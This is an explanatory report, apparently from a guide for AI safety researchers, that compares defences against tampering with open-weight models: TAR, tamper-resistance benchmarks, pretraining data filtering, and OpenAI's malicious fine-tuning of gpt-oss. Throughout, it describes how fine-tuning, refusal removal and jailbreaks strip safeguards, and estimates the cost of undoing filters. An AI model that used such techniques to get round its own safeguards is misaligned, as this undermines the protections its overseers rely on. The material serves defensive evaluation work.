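Two projects in 2026 tested defences side by side. One was *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the University of Waterloo's announcement that researchers had tampered with all 21 models they tested. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR.

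Hossain and colleagues subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. They scored the results from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer to a harmful request. They counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that condition, an attack could look successful even if it left a model that agrees to everything and knows very little.

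Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than any other published defence did. However, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the unmodified model. Eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The total loss is much larger than the 10.6 points in the original paper, although the tests differ.

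The researchers also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. The rebuilt TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, but the tampered models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

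These results apply to refusals, because TamperBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues did not study defences that work by keeping knowledge out of a model. Since TAR's main aim was to restrict knowledge, the benchmark is a better guide to TAR's side effects than to how well it restricts biosecurity knowledge.

The other project, *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, does test that knowledge. It measured eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step fine-tuning attacks, whereas most earlier studies tested a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

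Their score, the tamper resistance integral, combines two measurements at each step t. Safety, S(t), is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, C(t), is its average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The score multiplies the two and adds up the products over the whole attack, which lasts T steps:

**TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T**

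As printed, the formula would give scores in the hundreds for a run of 500 steps. The published scores are all below 1, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed also divided by the length of the run.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that two models undergo an attack of 200 steps, with a measurement every 100 steps.

| Step | Model A: safety | Model A: capability | Model A: product | Model B: safety | Model B: capability | Model B: product |
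|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

For Model A, the product averages 0.36 over the first hundred steps and 0.24 over the second, so its score over all 200 steps is 0.30. Model B scores 0.18 throughout. Model A wins although it loses most of its safety, because Model B had little capability from the start. Multiplying at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe but useless early in the attack and capable but unsafe later.

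The score has a limited range in practice. A model with no knowledge of biology would get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so its safety would be about 0.75. With a capability of 0.7, it would score about 0.53. A model with the same capability that got 70% of the biosecurity questions right would score 0.21.

The published scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.358. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering, scored best. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its training data, much of it synthetic, may have contained less dangerous material, but they did not test this.

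| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (no added defence) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no added defence) | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states during safety training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Representation rerouting disrupts the internal patterns associated with harmful content.

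TAR came last of the eleven. (The paper's text gives its score as 0.161, and the main table gives 0.145.) Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attacks, but its capability averaged only 0.144. It got fewer biosecurity questions right than random guessing would, most likely because it often failed to give a valid answer, which fits the formatting problems in TamperBench. Some of its apparent safety was probably due to malfunction.

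The small gaps between the other models mean little. Latent adversarial training beat the undefended Llama by 0.005, but changing one routine training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed also compared defended versions of Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, a later model, and used only 100 questions from each benchmark. The TAR model's collapse is far too large for these problems to explain.

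Both projects mostly measured resistance to fine-tuning. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, this is an incomplete measure of how well an open-weight model resists tampering.

### What researchers at a developer could add

All of these researchers worked outside the companies that make the models, and mostly on small models. None of TAR, the durability study and the two benchmarks applied a defence to a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, but neither had an added defence. It is therefore unclear whether a defence would reduce ordinary ability more or less in a flagship model than in a small one.

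TAR takes a lot of computing because it simulates many attacks, each of which involves training a copy of the model. Tamirisa and colleagues recommend a machine with eight high-end data-centre chips even for a model of 8 billion parameters. A safety researcher at a large developer might get enough computing time to run TAR on a flagship model at several values of λ₁ and λ₂, and plot how much ability the model loses for each gain in resistance. The researcher could also try adding the defence earlier in training, which an outsider who receives only the finished weights can't do.

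Access before release matters even more. Outside researchers found the faults in TAR only after its weights were public. Tamirisa and colleagues could ask people to switch to TAR-Bio-v2, but the first version stayed available, and Qi and colleagues tested both. This did no harm because the model was for research and based on weights that Meta had already published. If a developer released a flagship model because it trusted the defence, and then found the same fault, it could not withdraw the model. Before release, a team can have colleagues attack the defence, then repair it and test it again, and can tell executives if the repair fails.

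There is little public sign that developers use tamper-resistant training. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), public information did not suggest that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations, including tests of what their models could do without safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released soon afterwards, was an exception, but Casper and colleagues' review found no documentation of tamper-resistant training for gpt-oss or any other model family it covered. A developer may have adopted it since. In 2026, Meta did additional safety training before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

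Commercial incentives work against adopting TAR. A developer that shipped a model with the capability losses TAR causes would fall behind its competitors, and most customers would see no benefit. A safety team would have to reduce those losses to nearly zero before management was likely to accept them.

The most promising goal may be a more modest one, protecting safeguards against accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains were smaller on other models. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, and a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases, though Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's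 MMLU-Pro score by 8 points. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack.

Such a defence would not stop a capable misuser, but a bank or hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might keep more of the original safeguards. The model's developer could test this before release by fine-tuning the model on the kinds of data that customers use and measuring how well the safeguards still work.

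## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR, like refusal training, starts from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026, O'Brien and colleagues removed that material from the training data and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. The two lead authors, O'Brien and Casper, also led the survey of open technical problems, so the survey's favourable view of filtering isn't independent support for this study.

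### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Defences added after pretraining tend to leave the knowledge in the weights, where a little more training can recover it. A model whose training data never covered a subject has no such knowledge to recover. An attacker has to find documents that explain the subject and train the model on them until it learns the content. How well this safeguard works therefore depends on how hard those documents are to collect and on the price of computing.

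### How the filter worked

The filter targeted expert biology that is closely related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, which O'Brien and colleagues call biothreat proxy knowledge. They built and ran the filter in three steps.

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the target topics and listed their technical terms. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in those papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
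2. A simple program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the target knowledge. The researchers removed a document if any part of it scored above about 1%, so they preferred to remove too much.

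The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from English web pages. The last 50 billion tokens, a stage called annealing, had a larger share of scientific papers and worked examples. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but during annealing it kept the blocklisted scientific documents that the classifier approved.

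Building and running the filter took only 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model, even when the classifier checked the data for both stages of training. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and training a model took about five days on 128. The contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. They found that a model could score well on it without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the questions. The researchers removed those and kept 868. They also made a second version that doesn't show the model the four options and instead checks which answer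 it assigns the highest probability.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, annealing | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so some knowledge or test-taking skill remained. The general scores barely changed, and the weak filter's small gain may be due to chance.

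The unfiltered model was a weak baseline. The researchers stopped training once their models passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. On the 868-question subset, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 64.6%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model, but a commercial developer would have more to keep out.

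Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities.

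### How much tampering the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker by fine-tuning each model on 24,453 papers, including the ones the WMDP biology questions were drawn from. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. By their count, no earlier study of this kind had gone beyond 3,000 steps, and most had used far fewer.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, and with a version strengthened by latent adversarial training. The researchers left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and earlier tests had found serious side effects. The filtered models resisted attacks best in every comparison but one, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement. Circuit breaking did better against attacks that altered the model's internal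 activations, but only when the questions listed possible answers.

The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter to more people. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of biothreats. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents should therefore keep the protection without extra work. The same probably applies to most of the uncensored copies that 10a Labs counted. Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge of virology, so a beginner who downloads an uncensored copy of a filtered model gets one that will answer questions about virology but has little information to give.

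Filtering seems to be a weaker barrier against capable misusers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one attack of this size costs about $50 in rented computing.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training documents, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting them to be the main obstacle. WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and material about real weapons might be harder to assemble. But the papers in this attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. An attacker who wants published science needs to know which papers to pick, which is easier than producing the knowledge. The protection a filter gives therefore depends on the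 subject, and O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the success of the attack.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the cost of undoing filtering when the missing data is plentiful. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other predictions almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the viral sequences, which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

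### Combining filtering with other defences

Filtering and circuit breaking partly make up for each other's weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with both defenses resisted two kinds of attack better than a model with only one. One attack puts worked examples of the dangerous questions in the prompt, and the other changes the model's internal activations. Scores on the other tests were similar.

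The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the 24,453 papers to include errors, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. In one version the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and in the other the text was close to nonsense. The researchers expected this to confuse the filtered models further, but it often raised their scores on the biothreat questions. The fake papers may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. A safety team considering this method should take the failure seriously, because the idea sounds convincing enough that a team might ship it without testing.

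Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a related idea. They removed medical documents from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which pushed the model to predict medical text less well. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

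| Defence (model with about 1 billion parameters) | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and passages | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, and its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model. The absolute amounts are still small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, so undoing the plain filter took very little text by this measure. Part of the reason may be that a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style before it learns their facts. On medical exam questions, the largest suppressed model still did worse than the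 filtered one after a much longer attack.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still read dangerous information if a user pastes a paper containing it into the prompt or the model finds one with a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be answerable from memory by an expert, and easy for anyone else with the abstract but hard without it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because that defence disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combinations.

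Deep Ignorance gives one reason to worry less, which is that a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model. That is fair for the study's own test, in which the answer was in the abstract. The argument is weaker for a model that can read fifty papers, notice where they disagree and turn them into a plan, because a beginner lacks this help. Experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot show how large that risk is.

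O'Brien is more pessimistic in a post on the forum LessWrong. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He thinks a real solution would also prevent the model from reasoning about the subject when someone supplies the information, and that nobody knows how to build one that survives tampering.

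Filtering protects hosted models better than open-weight ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitor more text to inspect. There is no such monitor when someone runs the weights at home. For open weights, filtering mostly removes the ability to answer from memory, which matters less each year as models rely more on search.

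### Larger models

Experiments so far suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, at least among small models. A larger model might still use the few documents the filter missed, or related subjects, to work out what was removed.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual words and passages, so a mostly harmless document could stay in the data without its medical sentences. The largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

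Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtered models gained only 36% as much with size, though they kept 99% of the gains on other proteins. Even that smaller improvement is a concern, because the filtered models had seen no viral proteins. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed 63% of the gap between the largest filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed ahead.

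None of these models is close to the size of a flagship model. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then worse once a model is capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Only a developer with a large computing budget could run those tests at flagship size.

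### Hacking, useful biology and toxic language

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with a harmful request. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data without toxic text. The filtering barely helped against fine-tuning, and it made the model easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Touvron and colleagues had noticed something similar when they trained Llama 2.

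Hacking fits the first description badly. A developer could remove published attack code and guides to breaking into particular systems. But finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how programs work, and a model learns this from the same code that makes it a good programming assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that some skills with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. None of these experiments filtered out hacking knowledge. Safety teams should expect filtering to limit hacking much less than it limits dangerous biology, because removing the code that teaches it would also weaken programming, one of the abilities customers want most.

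In biology, it is hard to decide what to filter out. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Even the weak filter removed a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. The researchers also found obvious mistakes, such as the removal of an article on oil prices during the pandemic, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programming question about hiding source code. They think the false positive rate is high and that better engineering can lower it. Losing such documents would hardly affect scores on their general tests, but a hospital or vaccine company might notice the difference.

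Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text out of the training data made models slightly worse at biology but no worse at more distant subjects. A broader filter removes more dangerous knowledge but also more knowledge of related subjects, so developers have to decide how much usefulness to medical researchers they will give up. Those researchers can recover some of what the filter removed by putting papers in the prompt, but people who want to misuse the model can do the same.

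Filtering, as in *Deep Ignorance* and similar work, requires a separate model for each level of access. Other researchers want to produce two models from one training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the network, which the developer can then delete. A developer could publish the reduced weights and offer the full model to vetted biologists on its own servers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method, GRAM. In its comparison of five sets of permitted abilities, filtering needed a model for each set, and so five times as many parameters in total as one ordinary model. Anthropic says it has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or used it in any version of Claude.

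### Developers that filter their own models

Several developers say they filter for safety, but few explain what they did. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss says the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from other leading developers. None gave precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or whether the removal worked.

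Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies have the resources for such work but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns.

"Data filtering" can also mean something much narrower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Someone who reads only that a developer "filtered its data for safety" can't tell which kind of filtering the developer did.

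Specialised biology models are clearer examples. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since strengthened some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

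### Why the decision comes early

A safety team can add refusal training, circuit breaking or red-teaming after pretraining, but a data filter has to be ready before pretraining starts. Someone must choose the subjects to filter out, collect labelled examples, train the classifier and check what it removes while the pretraining team is still assembling the data. If the safety team raises the idea later, the developer can only release the model without the filter or repeat the run, which few managers would agree to pay for.

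A researcher who joins a post-training team therefore has little chance of getting a filter into the model the company is currently building. The better opportunity is the next model, and the researcher could prepare for it between training runs by building the classifier and training two small models, one with the filter and one without, to show managers what the company would lose by filtering. Even a set of runs on the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would be a small expense for a company that can afford to pretrain a leading model.

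Rathi and Radford's findings are a good argument for filtering by default. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer that regrets filtering could add the missing material back later at reasonable cost, although an attacker would still find this expensive. A developer that didn't filter has no comparable way to take the knowledge out.

They also found that the type of filter affects later safety training. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical words and passages refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and seldom refused other questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The people who design the filter therefore need to plan with the people who train refusals.

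A safety team can do some of this work without influence over pretraining. It can check that later training data does not reintroduce what the filter removed, which can happen because annealing data is often rich in scientific papers. It can test the finished model both with the dangerous documents in the prompt and after fine-tuning on public papers. It can also publish which subjects the filter covered, the share of documents it removed and the model's scores with and without it, details that other developers leave out.

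## gpt-oss: testing the worst version of a model before releasing it

OpenAI applied refusal training and data filtering to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published on 5 August 2025. These methods do not show how dangerous a model will be once someone tampers with it, so before release OpenAI's researchers tried to measure this by building the most harmful versions of the larger model they could and testing them.

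According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. People can therefore run either model on a smaller budget than the largest open-weight models require.

### Why tests of the released version mislead

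Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated misuse by counting how often the finished model refuses unsafe prompts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 contained a brief check of this kind, and that DeepSeek published no safety evaluations for R1. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such checks cover only the released version, which a capable misuser will modify.

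OpenAI found large differences between the released gpt-oss-120b and a version trained further to remove its refusals. On OpenAI's standard safety test, none of the released model's answers to requests about violent crime broke the company's rules. The further-trained version refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. On a set of detailed questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the further-trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

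Researchers at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the toolkit, call this difference the safety gap. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of biosecurity questions it answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them. It widened with model size across the Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 families, in models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

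For example, suppose that a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one answers 70%. Each complies with 10% of dangerous requests as released, and with 90% after someone strips its safeguards. The small model's score rises from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32. The large model's score rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. The refusals work equally well in both models, but the gap is larger for the large model because it knows more.

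The measure is rough. It tests knowledge and compliance on different sets of questions, and a model that knows no biology but complies with everything would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the biosecurity questions right. FAR.AI's researchers chose it because they knew of no benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk. The trend is still a warning to a safety team, because a good refusal rate is least informative for the most capable model the company makes.

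### The delay in July 2025

OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in mid-July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that it did not know how long this would take. He was cautious because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

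OpenAI released gpt-oss 25 days after Altman's post. This is better evidence that safety testing can delay a release than Meta's footnote about Llama 2, because OpenAI postponed the whole release, while Meta postponed only one of four model sizes. Altman did not say in his post what prompted the extra tests or who asked for them, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the safety team.

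### How OpenAI built the worst case

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained further versions, each to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field.

The two fields were biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's scaling framework, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. The team left that out of the malicious fine-tuning because gpt-oss was not close to the danger level there and had already been trained extensively on similar tasks.

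OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the attacker's budget was of the same order as the cost of the original training run. OpenAI ran its tests with the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and few misusers would have software as good.

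One question the tests had to answer was whether a tampered gpt-oss could reach the level that the framework calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

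OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download, by comparing it with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune these three, but it did use jailbreaks to get past their refusals.

### Results in biology

Four of OpenAI's own tests covered different obstacles that a person making a biological threat would face. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves. The table compares the tampered model's scores with those of human experts. An 80th-percentile expert scored higher than 80% of the group.

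| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Tampered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Detailed knowledge of the stages of making a threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
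| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model did well on questions that called for written knowledge but badly at working out why an experiment had failed. Its troubleshooting stayed below the expert level even after training aimed at that weakness.

The tampered model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. In the model card, which used the final release version, o3 scored higher on the tacit knowledge test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the tampered model on average matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

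Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of web search. Someone who only removes the model's refusals and gives it a browser therefore gets much of that improvement.

The tests also produced an awkward result for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the pretraining text from several biology datasets. It expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, but the two did about equally well. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text is a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal in that study. But it shows that a developer can report "filtering" that has no visible effect on the model's knowledge. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, since an attacker may gain little by putting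 the missing text back. However, they did not try this, and they list it as a step that might have made their worst case worse.

### Results in hacking

The main hacking test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the tampered model scored 3 percentage points below o3. The team also used five simulated computer networks where a model had to plan and carry out a whole intrusion, and every model scored zero on these without hints.

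Malicious fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The released gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help, and web search helped in only 4% of attempts. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or dropped a promising approach too early. Three other methods of improving its performance each added at most four points.

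An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of retries with this formula:

**pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))**

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how much each retry adds. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. A lower value means a model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, a hypothetical model with p = 0.1 would solve 72% of challenges in 12 independent attempts, but only 31% if α were 0.5.

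OpenAI's researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That many attempts would be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the tampered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

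### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data, results from a trial run of the method on o4-mini, and a one-hour question session.

The reviewers sent 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Several of these made the worst case more severe or the measurement more reliable:

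- OpenAI added training data aimed at troubleshooting, the model's weakest skill in biology.
- It built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so that a model could not have memorised them.
- It replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from failures of ability.
- It spelled out what it assumed about an attacker's money, skill and data.

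OpenAI turned down three urgent requests. One was to use a more elaborate agent set-up for every test, which OpenAI expected would bring little gain. Another was to count refusals in closed models differently. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, on the grounds that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.

The verdict that o3 was below the High threshold, and that a tampered gpt-oss was too, depended heavily on one disputed test, ProtocolQA. METR (2025), in its own account of the review published in October, described o3 as close to the threshold. On the four biology tests OpenAI had been using, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. That was a good reason to check ProtocolQA closely, and the check found that an earlier version had overstated the models' scores. OpenAI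 corrected it and ran all the models again. The verdict was also supported by TroubleshootingBench, where o3 again fell below the expert threshold.

METR sent 17 of the 22 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. It counts five of the six as implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides by a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology, set in advance, but did not share or explain them. Readers of the paper can see the model's results but can't tell which result would have stopped the release.

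### How far to trust the result

A test of this kind gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better team might get more out of it. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its hacking results, where its training data was small and left out whole skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software, and its agent set-ups were simple. Still, OpenAI was a very strong attacker. It knew the model better than anyone, had better training tools than almost any criminal, and tried several methods that failed. OpenAI's version is probably more dangerous than anything the groups most likely to misuse gpt-oss could make in the same time.

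Attackers have more time, though. They can keep working on a published model for years, while METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR also points out that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for honest reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse. The test did not cover that case, and the reviewers were not asked to assess it.

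Tools will improve after the model is released, which matters most for hacking, where the model failed through poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Better software around the model might correct some of those failures without any change to the weights. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better when they could delegate tasks to sub-agents, but did not use that set-up themselves. One reply is that by the time such tools exist, people seeking to misuse a model would rather use them with a newer and stronger open-weight one. That may well be true, but then gpt-oss looks safe only by comparison with later releases.

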